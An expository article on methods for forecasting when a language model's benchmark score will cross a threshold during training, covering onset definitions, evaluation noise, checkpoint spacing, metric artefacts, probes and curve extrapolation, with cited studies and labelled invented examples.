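# Forecasting when a model's benchmark score will cross a threshold during training

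## What it means to forecast the onset of a capability

Developers train a language model by feeding it text in batches and adjusting its parameters after each batch so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Some abilities improve throughout training, while others stay at the level of guessing for a long time and then appear within a short stretch. Forecasting the onset of a capability means using measurements from earlier in training to estimate when a test score will cross a chosen threshold, and how uncertain that estimate is.

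Such forecasts would help developers who must choose an architecture and dataset before seeing the result, policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, and people making business and investment decisions, according to Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They also matter for safety because a reassuring test halfway through training is weak evidence about the finished model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, mainly wanted to stop paying for unproductive training.

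### Runs, checkpoints and the smooth loss curve

A run is one complete training of a model. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can test each one like a finished model. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds differ only by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty runs of an open research model called Pythia, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. In these runs, the seed sets the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches. Each run lasts 143,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters) and has 154 checkpoints, close together at first and then one every thousand steps.

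Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave these same models a simple task, to continue a repeated string of digits. Among the smaller sizes some seeds learned it, at quite different steps, and some never did. In a run that succeeded, the probability of the right digit stayed tiny and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next.

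Developers usually monitor a run by watching the training loss, the average penalty for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next. The loss can fall smoothly even when a model suddenly gains an ability, mostly because it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose an ability matters for one token in ten thousand, and the probability the model gives those tokens jumps from 0.001 to 0.9. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it drops by about 6.8 on each of those tokens. The average over all tokens drops by less than 0.001, which is too small to notice in a total loss of around 2.

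Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, model such jumps as steep S-shaped drops in loss and show that many of them, occurring at different times, add up to a gentle slope. The more drops there are, the harder each one is to see. By grouping examples whose loss changed together, they found some of these drops, including the point at which a small model trained on addition learned to carry a digit.

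On real benchmarks the contrast can be stark. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the checkpoints of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions, accuracy sat near 25%, which is what guessing earns, until the training loss had come down to about 2.2. Only then did it climb. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene, it rose from the start. (Coarse scoring accounts for some reported jumps, though the flat stretch on MMLU also shows up under continuous measures.)

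### Induction heads and grokking

Most controlled experiments use one of two jumps, which are cheap to reproduce and which researchers understand fairly well from the inside.

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Petra Novak and now reaches "Petra" again, the head attends to "Novak" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward. The position that holds "Novak" therefore also carries information about "Petra", which the induction head uses to find the match.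 Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form within a narrow window early in training, in models of every size they examined with more than one layer, and that this appears only as a small bump in the training loss.

Grokking is a network's late jump from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, where they trained a small transformer on half of the division table modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97). The transformer got almost all of the training half right in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do the same on the other half.

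What happens during that long plateau matters for forecasting. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that they add numbers by turning them into rotations of a circle. This let them measure the circuit at earlier points in training. It had grown gradually while the test score barely changed, and the score jumped only once training removed the memorised answers. The circuit's growth is a precursor, meaning a measurable change, in behaviour or inside the network, that comes before the onset. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking carry over to large language models.

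### The forecasting task

Suppose a model is scored at checkpoints that fall at steps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$. Before seeing any scores, the forecaster (a person or a program) fixes a threshold $c$ and a rule for crossing it, such as "at or above $c$ at two checkpoints in a row". The onset $T$ is the first checkpoint at which the score crosses $c$ according to that rule, and $T = \infty$ if it never does. At step $t$, the forecaster has only the scores and any internal measurements up to $t$. While $t < T$, the forecaster must either give an interval $[L, U]$ with the probability that it contains $T$, or raise an alarm.

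The alarm version follows *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which allows one alarm per run. An alarm after the onset gets no credit, and giving no alarm on a run that reaches its onset counts as a miss.

The "date" of an onset is a position in training, which can be measured in steps or tokens. Snell and colleagues measure it by training loss instead, because models of different sizes tend to perform alike at the same loss. They also ask for a calibrated probability distribution over all the points where the onset might fall, rather than just a single best guess.

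Even after training ends, nobody knows exactly when the onset occurred. If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, an onset recorded at step 13,000 could have occurred at any point between steps 12,000 and 13,000. If the score is still at chance when the run ends, we know only that the onset did not occur during the run. Statisticians call both kinds of incomplete information censoring.

The hardest requirement to meet is that a forecast use no later measurements. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure around it, and then apply the measure to old checkpoints. This can show that a warning existed, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have known at the time which signal to watch and what value of it should count as a warning.

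### Whether, when and how high

"Predicting a capability" can mean predicting whether it will appear, when it will appear, or how high the final score will be. A forecast can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, Notsawo and colleagues used the strength of oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps to predict whether a network would grok within 10,000 steps, but not when.

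Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give an example of all three. They trained small language models while varying the context size (how many tokens the model can see at once), the batch size and the amount of repetition in the text. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Smaller batches delayed them, measured in training updates. Less repetition made them weaker without clearly changing when they formed.

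Chance also separately affects whether a model acquires a capability and how well it scores if it does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds and found that at many model sizes the scores split into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. The average score can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs score higher. Zhao and colleagues therefore want forecasts of both the probability of success and the score of a successful run.

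For dates, the bookkeeping is

$$P(T \le t) = P(\text{arrives}) \times P(T \le t \mid \text{arrives}).$$

If a forecaster is 80% sure that a capability will arrive, and 90% sure that its onset will fall in a given interval if it does, the overall probability they assign to that interval is 72%. A paper that tests its intervals only on runs where the capability arrived is testing the conditional 90%, not the overall 72%.

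### One invented run, two methods

In a hypothetical training run, a model is tested every 1,000 steps on 400 four-choice questions. The threshold is a score of 60% at two checkpoints in a row. The forecasting signal is an internal measurement, such as how strongly the best previous-token head attends to the previous token.

| Step | Score (%) | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 7,000 | 26 | 0.07 |
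| 8,000 | 27 | 0.12 |
| 9,000 | 29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 11,000 | 40 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 | 50 | 0.52 |
| 13,000 | 62 | 0.56 |
| 14,000 | 74 | 0.58 |

The onset is at step 13,000. A fitted regression estimates the parameters of a curve or statistical model from the earlier measurements and extrapolates it. A natural choice is the S-curve

$$s(t) = 25 + \frac{h - 25}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

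where $h$ is the final height, $k$ the steepness and $t_0$ the midpoint of the climb. At step 10,000 the forecaster fits it to the last four scores. If $h$ is 95, the curve crosses 60% at about step 12,800, which is very good. But if $h$ is 65 it crosses at about 14,400, and if $h$ is 55 it never crosses. All three curves pass within half a point of the same four scores. So the date depends on the final height, about which the early scores contain next to no information. Noise makes it worse: on 400 questions, luck alone typically moves a guessing model's score by about two points, so 26% and 27% could easily be nothing. An honest interval would be wide, perhaps 11,500 to 16,000 with some probability left over for "never".

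A precursor rule predicts that the onset will come within a fixed range of steps after a signal passes a set value. Suppose twenty earlier runs with other seeds have produced the rule "when the signal passes 0.10, expect the onset 4,000 to 6,000 steps later". If the signal passes 0.10 at step 8,000, when the score is still indistinguishable from guessing, the predicted onset is between steps 12,000 and 14,000. This forecast comes earlier than the regression's and gives a narrower range. However, it requires knowing which signal matters for this capability and having twenty comparable runs from which to learn the gap. If the new run differs from the old ones in some way that lengthens the gap, the rule does not adjust for it.

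The real methods are more elaborate versions of these. Snell and colleagues give checkpoints extra training on the task itself, which makes the onset happen early enough to observe, and then fit a regression to the results. When a previous-token score reaches 0.10, Howe's first rule for induction heads forecasts that the onset will come 825 to 1,125 steps later.

### What makes a forecast good

Lead time is the amount of training between the alarm and the onset, $T - t_{\text{alarm}}$. In the invented run, the precursor rule's alarm came 5,000 steps before the onset, and the regression's forecast came 3,000 steps before it. Accuracy is how close the forecast onset is to the actual one or, over many runs, how well the forecasts rank the onsets from earliest to latest. Coverage is the share of actual onsets that fall inside their prediction intervals, so 90% intervals should contain about nine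 in ten. A false alarm is an alarm on a run in which the capability never arrives.

A forecaster can do well on lead time, interval coverage, false alarms or accuracy alone without any skill. Raising an alarm at the first step of every run gives the longest possible lead time. An interval from the first step to the last covers every onset in between, and never raising an alarm avoids all false alarms. Even a constant forecast can be fairly accurate. In thirty runs that Howe trained with identical settings, the onsets fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecast of step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps.

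A rule can rank runs accurately by when onset occurs and still give too little warning to be useful. Take the rule "alarm when the score reaches 45%". In the invented run it fires at step 12,000, one checkpoint before the onset, when the model's score is already well into its climb. Over many runs it would put the onsets in nearly perfect order, since a run that reaches 45% early will usually reach 60% early too. Howe found this problem in practice. A rule based on the training loss ranked the thirty runs exactly as well as the precursor rule (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect), but its median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the precursor rule. Howe had planned to compare the two on ranking alone, but afterwards made it a requirement to report ranking and lead together.

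False alarms are hard to measure because doing so requires runs in which the capability never arrives. An ordinary run that ends at chance might have acquired the capability with more training, so an alarm on it was arguably correct. Howe therefore made blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form. Some used text without repetition, which gives induction heads nothing to learn from, and others used a single-layer model. Howe then allowed alarms on at most 5% of the runs without an onset and compared lead times under that cap.

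How strict the cap on false alarms should be depends on what people do in response to an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting which training texts a model will memorise, where a miss means training a full model that leaks the text and a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute. A forecaster in that position should accept many false alarms.

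## Deciding when a score has crossed the threshold

Checking a forecast requires an estimate of when the score actually crossed the threshold. That estimate depends on the rule for what counts as a crossing, chance variation in test scores, the spacing between checkpoints, the choice of horizontal axis, and how answers are graded.

### Five rules for a crossing

The simplest rule is to fix a threshold in advance and date the crossing to the first test that reaches it. A stricter version requires two consecutive tests to reach it. Howe uses the stricter rule for induction heads in small language models, with a threshold of 2 nats of copy advantage. Copy advantage measures how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, so a gain of 2 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about seven. The exact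 threshold matters a good deal on a benchmark that climbs slowly, but it hardly matters here because copy advantage jumps from near zero to nearly 10 nats.

Howe had earlier used a relative rule that defined the onset as the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum, but dropped it after late outliers broke it twice, once in the grokking experiments and once on a public Pythia model. Suppose copy advantage stays near 10 nats for most of a run and a single late checkpoint gives 24. Half of the maximum is then 12, so the recorded onset moves to that late checkpoint. The rule is also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over.

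Snell and colleagues, whose forecasting method fine-tunes early checkpoints, define the onset as the elbow of a broken line. They fit

$$s(L) = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $B$ the floor, $A$ the slope of the climb and $E$ the elbow. The score stays at $B$ until the loss has fallen to $E$ and rises in a straight line from there. The elbow marks the start of the climb, which can be invisible at the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, three checkpoints of their smallest model were already past the elbow but scored below 3%. Always giving the commonest answer in the training set earns 2.6%. Only the later scores of larger models showed where the elbow was.

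Baherwani and colleagues define the onset separately for each question, as the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token is correct. They first check that the final checkpoint gets the question right, then find the onset by binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a model that has learned the answer never loses it. They confirmed this for their tasks, but it isn't true of every ability, since Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia partly lost its induction heads late in training. A single question is also a narrow basis for dating a task's onset, because the onset varied between questions of the same task. That variation is partly why Baherwani and colleagues treated each question separately.

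Here is what the rules give for the invented run in the previous section, whose score rose from 25% at step 6,000 to 74% at step 14,000. (The single-question rule doesn't apply to an average score.)

| Rule | Onset (step) |
|---|---|
| Elbow of a fitted broken line | about 9,600 |
| Half of the run's maximum (37%) | 11,000 |
| First score of at least 60% | 13,000 |
| At least 60% on two consecutive tests | 13,000, confirmed at 14,000 |

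The dates differ by 3,400 steps even though they come from the same data. If the run had continued until the score reached 95%, the date under the half-of-maximum rule would have moved to step 12,000. So a forecast that seems to be off by 2,000 steps may just be based on a different definition of crossing.

### Luck on the test

Suppose a model's true score, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions, is 50%. On a test of 200 questions the standard error, the typical size of the luck in the measured score, is

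$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. About one test in twenty will be off by more than seven points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Now suppose the true score starts at 50% and rises by one point per checkpoint, so it reaches a threshold of 55% at the sixth checkpoint. At the first checkpoint the model already has a 9% chance of scoring 55% or more by luck, and by the fifth the chance is 42%. Because a single lucky test is enough to record an onset, the chance of having recorded one too early grows with each of these checkpoints. If every test draws 200 fresh questions, the recorded onset is as follows.

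| Rule | Too early | On time | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at or above 55% | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Two consecutive tests at or above 55% | 34% | 18% | 48% |

The two-test rule removes most of the bias towards early dates, but it still rarely hits the right checkpoint. The underlying trouble is the slow climb. As a rough guide,

$$\text{error in the date} \approx \frac{\text{error in the score}}{\text{slope of the score at the crossing}}.$$

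Here that is 3.5 checkpoints. In the invented run, which used 400 questions and was gaining 12 points per checkpoint, it is about a fifth of a checkpoint.

In practice, developers reuse the same questions at every checkpoint. If the 200 questions happen to suit the model, they raise every score in the series, and the score crosses the threshold earlier. Requiring two consecutive scores above the threshold does little to correct this, since both tests use the same questions.

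Scores also fluctuate because the model itself changes from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this on models with a billion parameters. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. Adding questions doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of noise. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes moving from 1,000-question samples to full test sets where possible and dropping some benchmarks, notably BoolQ. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, models tended to swing between giving the more common answer and the rarer one.

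Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise but adds a delay. When the score is rising steadily, an average of the latest five scores crosses the threshold two checkpoints after the score itself does.

A continuous metric can make real differences in performance much easier to distinguish from noise. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with the loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The ratio of the spread between models to the variation within one model's training rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. Their aim was to rank models and predict the scores of larger ones, so how much this would sharpen an estimate of when a score crosses a threshold is still a guess.

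### Between two checkpoints

Even a perfect test doesn't remove the censoring between checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 fall at about 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. There are no checkpoints in between, so a crossing in that gap can't be dated more precisely.

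Howe tested five sets of these checkpoints, from models of three sizes. Copy advantage was 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint. All five crossed the threshold somewhere in the same gap of 488 steps. Howe writes that they "cliff at the same token count", and takes this to be consistent with the view that the training setup fixes the timing. But one model could have crossed at step 520 and another at step 990, nearly twice as late. In Howe's thirty runs with identical settings, the latest onset came 1.31 times as late as the earliest. A spread of that size would fit inside the Pythia gap and go undetected.

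Public checkpoints for other models can be even further apart. In OLMo 2, another open family, Howe found the ability absent after 1 billion training tokens and present after 21 billion, the next checkpoint tested.

When a score crosses the threshold between two checkpoints, the crossing is most accurately recorded as an interval. Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint, which makes it easy to average over seeds but can be off by up to 500 steps for most of a Pythia run. The width of the interval also limits how precisely a forecast can be checked. If a forecast puts the crossing between steps 700 and 900, and the checkpoints show only that it happened between steps 512 and 1,000, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

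Researchers who train their own models can test more often. Baherwani and colleagues tested every ten steps in one set of runs. More frequent tests locate the crossing more precisely, but they also make it more likely that a score will cross the threshold early by chance. Requiring two consecutive tests above the threshold is also a much weaker safeguard when the tests are ten steps apart than when they are 1,000 apart. It would be safer to require the score to stay above the threshold for a fixed amount of training.

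### Steps, tokens, compute or loss

Within a run that keeps its batch size constant, the number of tokens processed is proportional to the number of steps. A run with batches twice as large processes the same text in half the steps. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, grows with both the number of tokens and the size of the model. When the Pythia models crossed in the same gap of tokens, the one with 410 million parameters had therefore used several times as much compute as the one with 70 million, so their onsets coincide when measured in tokens but not in compute.

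Training loss is the odd one out, since it measures how far the model has got instead of how much has gone into it. Du and colleagues found that the loss of about 2.2 at which MMLU left chance was also the turning point for three of their other eleven tests: the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. They write the score above chance as

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

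where $\eta$ is the loss threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Since models of different sizes trained on the same text score alike at the same loss, a threshold in loss carries over from a small model to a large one, which a threshold in steps does not.

Du and colleagues point out that loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so a loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to a model trained on different text. Snell and colleagues saw this problem when they compared two series of open models trained on different text. They measured the loss of both on the same held-out web pages, and the second series began to score above chance at a higher loss than the first.

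The other drawback is that a developer who wants a date has to convert the loss back into training, and the conversion magnifies errors. Take an invented run whose loss after $D$ billion tokens is

$$L(D) = 1.8 + 0.6\left(\frac{D}{100}\right)^{-0.3}.$$

The model reaches a loss of 2.3 after about 180 billion tokens, 2.2 after about 390 billion, and 2.1 after about a trillion. Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it falls within 0.1 nats of the true elbow. If the true elbow in this run is at 2.2, a successful forecast could still put the onset at less than half, or more than two and a half times, the actual number of tokens.

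The same stretching appears when the target is a model size. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would start to score above chance on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. That loss corresponds to a model with roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Onsets look more predictable when measured in loss partly because loss changes little during the late part of training, which uses most of the tokens and money.

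### Does the metric create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden onsets come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is $n$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors are independent,

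$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}.$$

For a five-token answer, raising $p$, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%. An equal increase, from 0.7 to 0.9, lifts it to 59%. Longer answers need a higher $p$ to reach the same accuracy. To reach 50%, $p$ must be 0.5 for one token, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. If $p$ is 0.3, the model gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, and it will more often than not score exactly zero on a 200-question test.

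Schaeffer and colleagues studied models of increasing size, but the same algebra applies to successive checkpoints in training. They checked the algebra on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept accuracy but added more test questions, even the smallest models were above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

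However, some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability given to the right option, and still found a flat stretch followed by a turning point. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the turning point, but was no better than 0.75, which a model gets by always giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. The models were learning to be suitably unsure without learning the answers, so this improvement doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Snell and colleagues also found that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, still jump under a continuous metric.

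Controlled experiments also suggest that some abrupt changes are not artefacts of the metric. Zhao and colleagues had found that runs with different seeds split into successes and failures on an addition task. To rule out an artefact of exact-match scoring, they instead measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, which cannot jump unless the model's predictions do. The runs still fell into two clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time in a small model.

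Researchers also disagree about how to recognise a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that divides the total range of results by the typical difference between neighbouring ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical difference is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent under Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off, although most people would call the rise to 90% a jump.

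Both sides seem to be right about different tests. Exact-match scoring of long answers can make steady progress look sudden, but it doesn't explain MMLU's flat stretch. A forecaster can find out which case applies by rescoring the saved checkpoints with a continuous metric. If that metric is already changing while accuracy is flat, the forecaster can extrapolate it, provided the change reflects knowledge of the answers. If it is flat too, the forecast will need another signal. In either case, the date when accuracy crosses the threshold may still be the one that matters, because a nearly correct program usually doesn't run and, as Snell and colleagues note, what people care about in practice is often all-or-nothing.

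### Cheaper scores from probes

Frequent testing takes a lot of compute when the model has to write out its answers, especially if it reasons at length first. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) estimate the score without generating answers in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They train a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal state after it has processed a question and outputs the probability that the model would answer correctly. The training labels come from one round of ordinary testing, in which the model answers each question several times. After that, the probe needs only one pass per question.

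On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, using probes cut the time per checkpoint from about 47 minutes to 3. On the version trained to reason at length, probes were over 230 times faster. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for predictions based on the model's loss. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

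Dating an onset depends on the average score, though, which the probe estimated less reliably. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters. The real score fell from 50% to 29%, while the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%. If the probe underestimates increases in the same way, its estimates will cross a threshold late or not at all. A probe trained before the onset also has few correct answers to learn from.

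Probes are therefore more useful for finding the stretch of training that contains the onset than for locating the onset within it. A developer could run a probe on every saved checkpoint, see where its estimates begin to change, and run the full tests on the checkpoints around that point.

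## Extrapolating the score's own history

The most direct way to forecast when a score will cross a threshold is to fit a curve to the scores measured so far and extend it to the threshold. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals and no earlier training runs. It can work once the score is climbing, but scores from before then contain very little information about when the crossing will happen. Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring tiny success rates, sorting the questions by difficulty, tracking scores on easier tests, and forecasting the loss first.

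### Fitting the curve and solving for the date

The forecaster first chooses a curve. For a test that a model can partly pass by guessing, the usual choice is the S-curve from the first section, known as a logistic curve. Its general form is

$$s(t) = g + \frac{h - g}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $g$ is the chance score, $a$ is the rate of the climb (written $k$ earlier), and $h$ and $t_0$ are still the final height and the midpoint. The score takes about $4.4/a$ steps to go from 10% to 90% of the way up.

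The forecaster then looks for the values of $h$, $a$ and $t_0$ that bring the curve closest to the scores, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps. Dividing each gap by the standard error of its score gives noisy scores less weight. Setting the fitted curve equal to the threshold $c$ gives the date:

$$T = t_0 + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{c - g}{h - c}$$

If the fitted height $h$ is no higher than $c$, there is no solution, and the forecast is that the score will never reach $c$. Some forecasters use the logarithm of the step count instead of the step count, which suits scores that gain a similar amount each time the number of steps doubles.

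Researchers used curve fitting to manage training runs well before anyone used it to predict onsets. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes a method by Domhan and colleagues that fits a weighted mix of several curve shapes to a run's partial history, then stops the run if it is unlikely to beat the best one so far. That decision needs only a rough estimate of the final score. Predicting an onset is harder because the forecaster has to say when a flat curve will start to rise.

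### When the climb becomes visible

Take a four-choice test with 1,000 questions. The standard error of a guessing model's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. Suppose the model will eventually get everything right, so that the score climbs 75 points. Well before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential:

$$s(t) - 25 \approx 75\,e^{-a(t_0 - t)}$$

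The rise reaches 1.4 points, or one standard error, when $a(t_0 - t) = \ln(75/1.4) \approx 4$, which is only about $4/a$ steps before the midpoint. Ten times as many questions would shrink the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, but because the rise is exponential, it would reach one standard error only $\ln\sqrt{10}/a \approx 1.15/a$ steps sooner.

| Questions | Standard error at chance (points) | Steps before midpoint when the rise is one standard error | Steps before midpoint when it is two |
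|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.2 | $3.5/a$ | $2.9/a$ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | $4.0/a$ | $3.3/a$ |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | $5.2/a$ | $4.5/a$ |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | $6.3/a$ | $5.6/a$ |

The amount of warning therefore depends on how long the climb takes, not on the length of the plateau before it. Suppose a score stays at chance for 100,000 steps and then makes most of its climb in 2,000. With 1,000 questions, the rise reaches one standard error about 1,800 steps before the midpoint of the climb, and with 10,000 questions about 2,300 steps before. Nearly all the earlier scores show only that the model is guessing. The most sudden onsets give the least warning, and they are the ones people most want to forecast.

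### What the first rise leaves open

Even when the score is visibly rising, the forecast crossing date can be wrong by a wide margin. Suppose $1/a$ is 1,000 steps, the threshold is 60%, and the forecaster knows that the final height is 100%. The model's true scores are 28.6% at 3,000 steps before the midpoint and 33.9% at 2,000 steps before it. The true score reaches 60% about 1,870 steps after the second checkpoint. If chance lowers the first measured score by 1.4 points, the climb looks steeper, and the curve through the two scores reaches 60% after only 1,230 steps. If chance raises that score by 1.4 points instead, the forecast is 2,880 steps.

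In practice the final height $h$ is also unknown, and the crossing date depends heavily on it, as in the invented run in the first section. The early scores don't determine $h$ because, in the exponential part of the curve, $h$ and the midpoint $t_0$ appear only in the combination $(h-g)e^{-at_0}$, so a lower height with an earlier midpoint can give the same early scores. On a four-choice test, a curve that ends at 50% has nearly the same early part as one that ends at 100% if its midpoint comes $1.1/a$ steps sooner, but it never crosses a threshold of 60%.

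The early rise may also not be the start of the jump being forecast. In Howe's thirty runs with identical settings, copy advantage rose gradually before it jumped, but this rise had no relation to when the jump came (a rank correlation of −0.03). Copy advantage is a continuous measure, so coarse scoring doesn't explain the result. However, the jumps all began within 1,750 steps of one another, so early behaviour might still distinguish runs whose jumps begin much further apart.

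Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried the direct fit on the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to the scores of checkpoints up to step 80,000, using the logarithm of the step count, and extrapolated it to step 1.4 million. The average error was 5.5 percentage points. On HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, it was 10.5 points, even though the curve had fitted the early checkpoints well. They forecast scores, not when a score would cross a threshold. But if a benchmark gains five points each time training doubles, an error of 5.5 points changes the predicted number of steps to reach a threshold by a factor of about two.

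### Measuring success rates near zero

On some tests, such as writing a working program, a model that lacks the skill will almost never succeed by luck, so even one success in 100,000 attempts is informative. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this in a method called PassUntil, described in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model kept writing answers to a problem until a set number of them, usually one or two, passed the test, or until it had made about 100,000 attempts. If it took $K$ attempts to get $r$ passes, the estimated success rate was $r/K$.

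If the success rate followed a logistic curve even at very low values and ended at 100%, it would reach one in 100,000 about $11.5/a$ steps before the midpoint, compared with $4/a$ for the rise on the four-choice test. Repeated sampling doesn't help as much on a four-choice test, because lucky guesses obscure the real successes. At $11.5/a$ steps before the midpoint, about three billion answers would be needed for the real improvement to equal one standard error. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict PassUntil to tasks where the chance score is zero.

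They used it to predict larger models from smaller ones. The loss on each token of an answer tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters $N$, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This leads to

$$\text{success rate} \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \ln(-\ln \text{success rate}) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N,$$

so a forecaster can take logarithms twice and fit a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest from the others. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%.

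That was the best of four such predictions. The others were off by 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The best prediction also required a separate curve for each problem, and it also used the loss on the correct answer for problems the small models hardly ever passed. A single curve for the whole benchmark gave 6.55%.

The extrapolation was also short, from a largest fitted model of 1.5 billion parameters to a target of 2.4 billion. Solving for a distant threshold is much less certain. On the single HumanEval curve, a 50% success rate would take about 280 billion parameters. If the exponent $\alpha$ were higher or lower by 0.02, the estimate would be 190 or 420 billion.

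Some tasks also did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require the model to learn an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success grew increasingly faster than the line predicted, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. A line fitted to the early part of an accelerating task predicts the onset too late, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast.

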